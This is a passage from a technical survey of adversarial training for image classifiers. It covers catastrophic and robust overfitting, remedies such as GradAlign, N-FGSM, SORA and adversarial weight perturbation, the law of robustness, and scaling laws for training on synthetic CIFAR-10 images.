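In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to classify by the pattern instead of the rest of the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial*, propose that single-step training can create such a trigger by accident. FGSM uses the correct label to compute how to change an image, so the change can contain information about the label. A network that uses this information can classify FGSM images correctly without becoming robust.

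Adding a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average pattern for its class left random-start FGSM training with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of zero, although clean accuracy was 73.34% instead of 80.80%. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images helped briefly, but the collapse returned. Penalising weights that lie far from the average of their layer kept training stable.

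Zhao and colleagues also found that the FGSM directions formed separate clusters for each class in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Strong class-specific triggers in the perturbations would be expected to produce the reverse. They conclude that the triggers are weak and that, in the collapsed network, a separate pathway unrelated to the image's content produces most of the gradient.

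### Whether the explanations conflict

Each account makes predictions that the researchers could check:

| Account | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost linearity | Keeping gradients aligned prevents collapse | Held on CIFAR-10 up to 32/255 |
| Abnormal examples | Suppressing them prevents collapse | Held at 16/255, but failed on a medical dataset at 8/255 |
| Triggers | Breaking up class patterns prevents collapse | Held on CIFAR-10 |
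| Weight drift | Resetting to the average restores robustness | Held for Pan's method, not for plain FGSM |

These explanations are mostly compatible. Curvature makes the step overshoot, overshooting produces abnormal examples, and a network that trains on them could learn to exploit the perturbation. The timing in an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues followed batch by batch supports this order. Gradient alignment started to drop at batch 3775, FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3825, and the share of abnormal examples changed later than the alignment did. Abnormal examples therefore seem more like a stage of the collapse than its first cause.

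The trigger and drift accounts differ on whether the network gains anything by collapsing. If it gains a useful trigger, its training loss should fall. Pan found no improvement in loss at the collapsed weights, but in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network the loss under FGSM fell, and in their deep one FGSM accuracy doubled. Label smoothing may account for part of the difference, because it penalises confident predictions even when they are correct. Measuring both kinds of loss on the same run would help settle this.

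They also differ on where the network changes. If the trigger had its own small set of weights, restoring those weights should repair the network. Pan restored the parts that had changed most, but validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The damage seems to be spread through features that the network also uses for ordinary images.

### Random starts and larger noise

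Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by showing the network points throughout the ball, while plain FGSM produces only corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled this out by moving every PGD training image to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training.

One argument is that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. After clipping, some values end up inside the ball, and the typical perturbation at ε = 8/255 is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% with early stopping, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also reports no collapse with a step of 4/255. With short steps, however, the network never trains on the outer part of the ball.

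de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found that larger changes can work too. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε to each value, takes a full FGSM step from there, and does not clip the result to the ball. At ε = 8/255, a value can move by as much as 24/255. Clipping can undo the attack: if the noise has already raised a value by 8/255, a further step upwards has no effect. Without clipping, the full step always counts.

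N-FGSM perturbs inputs more than random-start FGSM does and still avoids collapse, so perturbation size alone can't be the cause. The loss surface after N-FGSM training was smooth, as it is when training penalises curvature directly, which fits the linearity account. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at a similar method by simplifying a penalty on misaligned gradients until only the noise was left.

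### Gradient alignment

That penalty, GradAlign, comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. It adds to the loss a multiple of

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is a random change within the ball. The penalty directly preserves the property that FGSM relies on. It does not make a network robust without an attack in training, and it requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM.

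At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 47.58% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 50.04% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, the figures were 28.88% and 33.24%. Random-start FGSM and the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues had no robustness left at 16/255. Two-step PGD training averaged 9.92% at that size, with large differences between runs, so a second attack step does not reliably prevent the collapse.

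### The quadratic upper bound

A different approach keeps the single-step attack and changes the loss that the network trains on. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use the fact that cross-entropy curves only gently as a function of the network's scores. If an attack changes the scores by Δ, then

loss on the attacked image ≤ clean loss + Δ·g + ¼‖Δ‖²

where g is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the scores. This gradient is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class, so it needs no extra backward pass.

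For example, suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 80%, and the attack lowers that class's score by 1 and raises the other's by 1. The clean loss is 0.22, the second term is 0.40 and the third is 0.50, so the bound is 1.12. The actual loss on the attacked image is 1.05. Training on the bound penalises every change in the scores, which flattens the loss around the image. But like the usual adversarial loss, the bound covers only the image that the attack found.

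You and Lee tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with one small network design:

| Training | AutoAttack | With the bound | Hours | Hours with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.34% | 38.48% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% | 2.34 | 2.64 |

The bound helps three of these methods and harms random-start FGSM. You and Lee suggest that random-start FGSM often produces poor adversarial examples, so the bound smooths the loss in the wrong places. The bound is therefore an addition to a stable method and does not itself prevent collapse. The table also shows that, on this hardware, GradAlign took longer than the ten-step training it was meant to replace and was less robust.

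### Second-order steps

Teymourian and colleagues instead adjust the length of the step to the curvature. Their method, SORA, compares the slope of the loss in the attack direction at the start of the step with the slope at the end. If v is the share of the slope that remains after a step of length α₀, and the slope falls steadily, it reaches zero at

α* = α₀ / (1 − v)

In the earlier example, the slope is 0.2 at the start and 0.08 after a step of 2/255, so v is 0.4 and α* is 3.3/255, which is where the loss peaks. Single-step training already computes the gradients that give both slopes, one for the attack and one for the weight update, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

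SORA keeps a running average of v, applies it to the next batch, and sets α₀ to 0.02, or about 5/255. It limits α* to 2ε. Each attack starts from a random point, and SORA draws a random step size between 0 and α* for every input value. At ε = 8/255, α* is at its limit whenever v is above about 0.68, and drops to 10/255 if v falls to 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum almost all the time, so the adjustment hardly mattered. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures, removing the adjustment reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

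### Where each remedy fails

Published limits depend on the dataset and on details of training:

| Remedy | Avoids collapse | Collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | CIFAR-10 up to 9/255 in one study | CIFAR-10 at 10/255 in that study and at 8/255 in another; SVHN at 6/255 |
| N-FGSM | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at the sizes tested | PathMNIST at 8/255 |
| GradAlign | CIFAR-10 up to 32/255, SVHN up to 12/255 | No collapse in these tests |
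| Quadratic bound | Tested at 8/255 as an addition to other methods | Lowers accuracy with a random start at 8/255 |
| SORA | CIFAR-10, PathMNIST and other datasets at 8/255 | No collapse in these tests |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. In the two studies of random starts, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same small network design as de Jorge and colleagues, also for 30 epochs. The disagreement between the studies suggests that the standard limit of 8/255 is close to the largest at which random-start FGSM avoids catastrophic overfitting. In the benchmark results that Pan reports, random-start FGSM averaged 43.09% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 5.33 points, while the standard deviation for N-FGSM was 0.41 points.

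A network can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still be of little use. With GradAlign at a perturbation size of 32/255, clean accuracy was only 23.07%, and robust accuracy was 12.93%, little better than the 10% from always predicting the same class.

Results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over reliably to other image datasets. On ImageNet at 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, the reverse of the usual pattern, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat the run. On PathMNIST at 8/255, N-FGSM kept 1.90% under AutoAttack and Lin's penalty on abnormal examples kept 1.89%, while SORA kept 35.54%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. Repeating such a search for each new dataset can easily use up the time that single-step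 training is meant to save.

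## Robust overfitting and generalisation to new images

An adversarially trained network can do worse than its training results suggest when the attack is stronger or the images are new. New images usually lower accuracy more. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by three points. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a similar network that, under PGD, classified almost all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, a drop of about 50 points.

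### The peak and the decline

Part of this gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Soon after they first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100, robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

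| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy at the peak | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, the decline is gradual and affects only new images. Clean accuracy gives no warning, because it usually goes on improving.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES came from a checkpoint taken soon after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, with the same network design and attack as in the TRADES paper, reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues concluded that PGD training with early stopping could match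 virtually all the gains of recent methods.

Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy gives it an unfair advantage, so they also tried choosing it with held-out data on a smaller network. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured accuracy on attacked versions of them during training, and kept the checkpoint that did best. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set. Smoother learning-rate schedules only lowered the peak accuracy. Training to the end with penalties on large weights, or with either of two standard ways of altering the training images, did no better than early stopping.

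### Why robust learning can need more examples

Early stopping avoids the decline but leaves a large gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues argued that this gap may be unavoidable when data are limited. They gave an example in which robust learning needs many labelled inputs, while ordinary learning needs only one.

Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. One class is centred at θ and the other at −θ, where each entry of θ is about 1 in size. An input equals the centre of its class plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The learner is given one labelled input x and uses y·x as the weights of a linear classifier.

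If d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the noise in each entry is five times the signal. On a new input, the score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. The noise in the weights does little harm here because it is multiplied by the new input's own noise, and most of the products cancel.

As in any linear model, the attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so noise that increases this sum strengthens the attack. If the weights were exactly θ, the sum would be 10,000, but the noise in the single example raises it to about 40,700. At ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, slightly more than the average score, and accuracy drops to around half. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the noise shrinks and the sum falls to about 15,100. The attack then lowers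 the score by only 3,800, and the classifier is almost always right again.

In general, Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging gives at most 1% robust error once the number of examples n reaches a constant times ε²√d. They also proved that no learning method, linear or otherwise, can do much better than guessing when

n ≤ constant × ε²√d / log d

In the second proof, the attacker has the learner's own examples. The attacker uses them to compute the best estimate of θ, then subtracts it from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only those examples. The attack is allowed as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds ε. This holds when there are few examples, because the best estimate is then close to zero.

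The result depends on several assumptions. The centre θ is random, so the learner has no prior knowledge about which features matter. The noise grows as the fourth root of d, which makes θ hard to estimate, though one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The attack size ε must also stay a fixed fraction of the signal as d grows. If ε is below ¼d^(−1/4), which is 0.025 in the example above, one example is enough for robustness too.

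The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of noise. If every entry is exactly +1 or −1, with random flips as the noise, a classifier can round each entry before using it. This undoes any change smaller than 1, and one training example is again enough. In real data, Schmidt and colleagues found that a built-in thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The square root of d therefore applies to the earlier case and is not a general formula for photographs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can even widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

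### Images that the network can only memorise

In the Gaussian example, the damage comes from noise that the learner has copied into its weights. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for the training images that cause real networks to copy noise in this way. They used six methods to train 60 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10 and tested each copy at its peak. Under PGD-10, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images.

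After the peak, a network learns to classify these images anyway. To find out how, Lee and Chung shuffled the images' labels and trained again. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the mislabelled images, and its test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. It was evidently memorising these images, since training on their correct labels didn't help it classify new ones. Shuffling the labels of the same number of easy images severely reduced test accuracy.

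Between the peak and the end of PGD training, 10.2% of the test images went from robust to non-robust, while 3.3% went the other way. Without an attack, the final network still correctly classified more than 95% of the images that had lost robustness, but its accuracy on them fell almost to zero as the attack grew to 8/255. Its decision boundary had moved closer to these images. The same happens in the Gaussian example, where memorised noise hardly affects clean accuracy but makes attacks much more effective.

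Lee and Chung argue that the hard images are not simply badly labelled, because the number of them depends on the network's size. For a much wider network, the number of hard images shared by all 60 copies fell to 1,559. This is suggestive, but larger networks can also memorise more before they peak, so the drop does not prove that they found useful features in the other images.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the attack makes labels unreliable. An altered photograph of a cat may look slightly more like a dog, yet training still treats it as certainly a cat. If the right label for such images were "90% cat", labelling them all "cat" would be equivalent to getting 10% of the labels wrong. The mismatch should grow with ε and with the share of ambiguous images, and in their experiments robust overfitting worsened with both.

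Their most direct test used ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images. The network clearly overfitted with changes of up to 16/255. With random noise, which should not push an image towards another class, it did not overfit even at 80/255. The attacks probably make the labels of most images slightly less certain rather than wrong. People can usually still name the object at 8/255, but even changes of 2/255 influence which class they think an image resembles.

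Dong and colleagues also found that when they trained a fairly large network for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust test error rose but eventually fell again. Networks trained on wrong labels follow a similar curve, known as double descent. Rice and colleagues had treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate, but had not trained for nearly as long. Lin also reports that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve excessive memorisation of particular training patterns.

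### Sharp minima and adversarial weight perturbation

Memorisation may also leave the network at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured sharpness by moving a network's weights in random directions and attacking the images afresh at each point. The loss surface stayed flat until robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103, then became steadily sharper as the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened. TRADES, MART and early stopping all gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than full-length PGD training.

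A flat surface alone doesn't ensure high test accuracy. Early stopping gave the flattest surface of the methods compared but not the highest test accuracy, because it ended training when robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. Training for twice as many epochs would have raised that figure to about 80%.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to keep the surface flat while training continues. Each iteration attacks the weights as well as the images:

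1. Attack the batch of images with PGD as usual.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and move the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch. Limit the move in each layer to a small fraction of that layer's size, such as 0.5%.
3. Compute the weight gradient at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there.

If v is the change to the weights and η the learning rate, the update is

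w ← w − η × gradient of the loss at (w + v)

The network therefore learns weights whose neighbours also have low loss. The extra step adds about 8% to training time. On a small CIFAR-10 network, AWP raised the best accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39%, and the accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. It nearly eliminated the decline and also beat early stopping. The gains held up under AutoAttack on wider networks:

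| Training | AutoAttack | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Robust self-training with extra images | 59.53% | 60.05% |

The gain is smallest where extra images have already reduced overfitting. Random changes to the weights hardly helped at any size. They flattened the surface only when they were about as large as the weights, and at that size the network could no longer learn well. AWP also did harm when its changes were too large. These experiments support sharpness as a cause better than the earlier correlation does, although attacking the weights could also help by making images harder to memorise.

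### Weight averaging and varied images

Weight averaging leaves training unchanged. The trainer keeps a running average of the weights, as Pan did for the resets, but uses it as the final network. Each update retains a share τ of the old average, called the decay rate. With τ = 0.999, the last 1,000 updates make up about 63% of the average. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the averaged network still overfits, because worse weights from later in training gradually replace the good ones from the peak.

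Averaging works much better if the current weights stop getting worse. One way to achieve this is data augmentation, which alters the training images before the attack. The usual kind, pad-and-crop, shifts each image by a few pixels. CutMix replaces a rectangular patch of one image with a patch from another. Rebuffi and colleagues combined both kinds with averaging on a wide CIFAR-10 network. They stopped every run early, and tested with AutoAttack's two main attacks plus another strong one:

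| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% |

CutMix alone is slightly worse than pad-and-crop, which explains why earlier researchers dismissed such methods. With averaging, it is three points better. On a network with 267 million weights, it raised robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07%. CutMix also raised clean accuracy on the wide networks, but lowered it from 83.12% to 80.57% on a small one.

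Averaging weights acts like a vote among many networks, which helps if the networks are equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run. Their robust accuracies were almost the same, but of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on about 888 that the other two both got right. A longer average always helped with CutMix, but with pad-and-crop the best τ was 0.9925, an average over little more than the last hundred updates, because a longer one included too many overfitted weights.

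MixUp, which blends two whole images, gained only 0.9 points over pad-and-crop. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys the fine local detail that a robust network needs, while CutMix preserves it inside each patch.

### Why a more robust teacher can produce a worse student

Adversarial distillation replaces the fixed labels with the predictions of a robust network, the teacher. The trainer attacks the images as usual, then teaches a second network, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities on them. If some labels are too certain, less certain ones should reduce overfitting. Dong and colleagues proposed a version that uses an adversarially trained teacher and automatically adjusts how confident its labels are.

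The results depend heavily on the teacher. When Lee and Chung trained a new copy of a network with the original's best checkpoint as the teacher, overfitting decreased, but using the last checkpoint made it worse. Strong teachers from RobustBench often did harm. Lee and Chung tested two of them with five distillation methods. The teacher with 66.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack produced students that averaged 40.68%, while the one with 57.71% produced students that averaged 50.59%. The first teacher's students had lost 7.2 points since their peak, compared with 0.5 points for the second teacher's students.

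The difference comes from the probabilities the teachers assign on hard images. The gradient on the student's score for a class is proportional to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. Suppose the student gives the correct class 20% on a hard image. The gap is 80 points with an ordinary label, which puts 100% on the correct class, and 75 points with a teacher that gives it 95%. If the student can't find the features that the teacher relies on, it can close the gap only by memorising the image. With a teacher that gives the correct class 30%, the gap is just 10 points, so there is little pressure to memorise.

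Lee and Chung measured a teacher's uncertainty on these images by its entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 2.30 when all ten classes are equally likely. Four teachers gave these results with the same small student design:

| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Teacher's entropy | Student's robust accuracy at 2/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.94% | 1.91 | 80.18% | 55.47% |
| 64.20% | 1.58 | 81.42% | 53.48% |
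| 73.71% | 0.87 | 79.89% | 44.39% |
| 63.38% | 0.20 | 79.46% | 41.85% |

At 8/255, the students' ranking follows their teachers' uncertainty rather than their teachers' robustness, and the student of the most robust teacher comes third. At 2/255, where there were only 38 training images on which every network failed, the choice of teacher hardly matters, as the explanation predicts.

They also proved the effect for a two-layer student network that cannot detect one of two useful features. Its robust error on new inputs ends up at about one half or higher with a confident teacher, but goes to zero with an uncertain one. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the feature, so the evidence that real students have this limitation comes from the experiments. In practice, a trainer can use a single reference network to find the hard images, then pick a teacher that is uncertain about them.

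### The law of robustness

Fitting noisy labels smoothly may also require a much larger network than simply fitting them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version of this for a broad range of models. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change with distance in the input. For n training examples, d input values and p adjustable weights, the result is roughly

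L ≥ √(nd / p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. About n weights are normally enough to fit n labels, but keeping L near 1 takes about n × d.

The law follows from counting functions. Under a condition called isoperimetry, a smooth function in many dimensions stays near its average on almost all inputs. A fixed function therefore has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²) of departing from its average on enough random examples to fit their noisy labels. A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so we can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

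For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The wide networks described above from Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments have between 36 and 267 million weights, so the law offers one possible reason why larger networks do better. The comparison is rough because real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The law also requires that the labels are noisy, that the network fits them more closely than the noise warrants, and that its weights are limited in size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the last restriction for simple networks. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on a standard probability bound only when L is below about √d.

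Under these conditions, a network must be large to be robust, but size alone is not enough. Large networks with ordinary training still misclassify almost every attacked image. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training, but their accuracy still fell between the two.

The law concerns the fit to training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left its connection to robust accuracy on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, link the two through the gap between training and test loss under attack. For squared error, they prove that

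gap ≥ σ² − (√(clean training error) + Lρ)²

where σ² is now the variance of the label noise and ρ is the size of the attack in ordinary straight-line distance. If σ² is 0.25, the training error is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. No predictor can have an average error below σ² on new data, so a smooth network that has fitted the noise must do worse there.

From this gap they derive a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d). Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, had already obtained the same rate for fitting the training data, without assuming isoperimetry. More and colleagues' bound also depends on ρ when they consider only functions with small loss under attack.

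Neither form is very informative about networks of practical size. For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004. The bound on the gap is also largest when ρ is zero, so it describes the harm from fitting noisy labels in general and cannot explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training. It is, however, consistent with the experimental finding that a network can fit its training data closely and smoothly and still fail on new images.

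## More data, synthetic images and larger models

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Since 2019, researchers have raised robust accuracy mainly by adding more images and using larger networks that can learn from them. The best RobustBench entry without added images has a robust accuracy of 58.09% at 8/255. The top entry overall, which trained on 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71%.

Training on the original images alone can reach slightly more than 58.09%. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% with CutMix, weight averaging and a very large network, but the leaderboard does not list this result.

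### From unlabelled photographs to synthetic images

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them predicted labels. RobustBench lists their network at 59.53% robust accuracy. In 2021, other groups began adding generated images instead. They trained the generator on CIFAR-10 itself, so RobustBench does not count its output as extra data.

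Networks also grew over this period, so the fairest way to see the effect of the images is to hold the network design fixed. These results are all for one wide network with about 36 million weights:

| Year | Added images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None, with CutMix and weight averaging | 57.50% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 60.73% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 63.38% |
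| 2023 | 1 million synthetic, newer generator | 63.35% |
| 2023 | 20 million synthetic, newer generator | 67.31% |

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), one million images from the newer generator gave as much robust accuracy as 100 million from the older one, although other training settings also changed. The same method reached 70.69% with 50 million images and a network of 267 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% with 366 million weights.

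### Making, labelling and mixing the images

The 2023 recipe generates images with a diffusion model called EDM. Such a model usually takes a class as input, so an image generated for the class "frog" already has that label. The label is wrong if the model produces a poor frog or something else.

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the statistics of generated and real images, as an image-recognition network represents them, and is zero when they match. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the quality by changing how many steps the generator took to turn noise into an image. EDM's FID was 1.82 with 20 steps, 2.48 with 10 and 35.54 with 5. The best of their three generators reached 1.65.

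Most recipes mix real and synthetic images in every batch. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried different proportions with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. All the runs were equally long:

| Synthetic share | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
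| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

With no synthetic images, the network trained on each real photograph about 1,000 times. With 90% synthetic images, it trained on each one about 100 times, which left much less opportunity to memorise them. Real photographs hardly matter once there are enough synthetic ones. Bartoldson and colleagues used one real image for every seven synthetic ones in their record run, but a network they trained on synthetic images alone still reached 71.7%, one point above the 2023 record.

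Synthetic images can't contain information about a class that was missing from the generator's training data. Their benefit must come from the generator having already learned how the 50,000 photographs vary, which the classifier would otherwise have to learn during adversarial training.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, transferred some of that knowledge directly. They gave a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each training image and recorded its internal features. An added loss term then trained the classifier to produce similar features for the attacked image. This lengthened CIFAR-10 training by only about 4%:

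| Synthetic images | Without the features | With the features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |

The gain from the added features shrinks as the number of synthetic images grows, so the features and the images seem to provide some of the same benefit. Without synthetic images, clean accuracy also rose, from 84.62% to 89.18%. The features have to come from a generator. When Huang and colleagues took them from an ordinary classifier trained on the same noisy images, robust accuracy in the one-million-image setting fell to 62.62%, below the result with no added features.

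They also doubt that image quality is the main reason synthetic data works. Earlier research had found synthetic images easier to classify than real ones, and in their own tests a network trained with synthetic images needed fewer independent features to keep its clean accuracy. Easier images could help by showing each class more clearly. Even so, Bartoldson and colleagues found that image quality had a large effect when they varied it and kept the rest of the recipe the same.

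### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. Their fits used eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, and seven levels of synthetic image quality, mostly with between 5 and 100 million images. The networks trained on nearly every image only once.

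Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images, with N weights and D training images, is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the number of images grows. E is what remains when both are unlimited, and it is larger for poorer images. L is the TRADES loss with β = 5, so it reflects both clean and attacked performance. A straight line converts it to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

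accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

This attack gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula's constants for model size and data to 40 runs with the best generator, and the constants for image quality to runs at three other quality levels. The formula predicted results well for two image sources left out of the fitting. It fitted poorly for the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54.

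Putting different FIDs into the formula shows how much quality matters. The middle column is for the 2023 record's network size, 267 million weights, and 100 million training images:

| Images | FID | Predicted accuracy | With unlimited weights and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 65.0% | 75.8% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| Best generator | 1.65 | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Perfect generator | 0 | 74.3% | 89.8% |

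A network trained on seven-step images would never exceed 76%, however many images it had. With images from a perfect generator, a network of a size researchers have already trained would come close to 76%.

### Dividing a training budget

A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The number is higher because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, and because one iteration of adversarial training takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, 21 of them for the ten-step attack.

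A fixed budget therefore fixes N × D, and the trainer has to choose between a larger network and more images. The 2023 record used 267 million weights and showed the network about 100 million images, for a total of 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. At the best generator's quality, the formula gives these results for three ways to spend that budget:

| Weights | Images | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss | Predicted accuracy |
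|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| 93 million | 287 million | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 27 million | 1 billion | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.735 | 70.6% |

The remaining 0.561 is E, which is the same in every row. The middle row is the optimum, where moving a little of the budget either way would raise one term by as much as it lowered the other. The 2023 network was therefore too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-weight network with the same budget. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the 2023 record. The formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points, so some of the improvement may come from better images.

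The optimal network size grows as the compute budget to the power 0.48, and the optimal number of images as the budget to the power 0.52. A hundred times the budget therefore calls for roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as many images. Hoffmann and colleagues found a nearly identical split for language models in 2022. When the images are poor, adding more of them helps less, so more of the budget should go into the network. In a separate analysis, which read the best combinations directly from the training curves, the exponent for network size was 0.56 with good images and 0.73 with the worst.

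The optimum is also fairly flat. Halving the network's size and training on more images to compensate takes only about 10% more training computation, and the smaller network takes less computation to run. But the network can't be shrunk indefinitely, because the smallest networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues left such runs out of the fit, so the last row of the table is probably too optimistic. Including those runs hardly changed the constants.

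### How far to trust the predicted plateau

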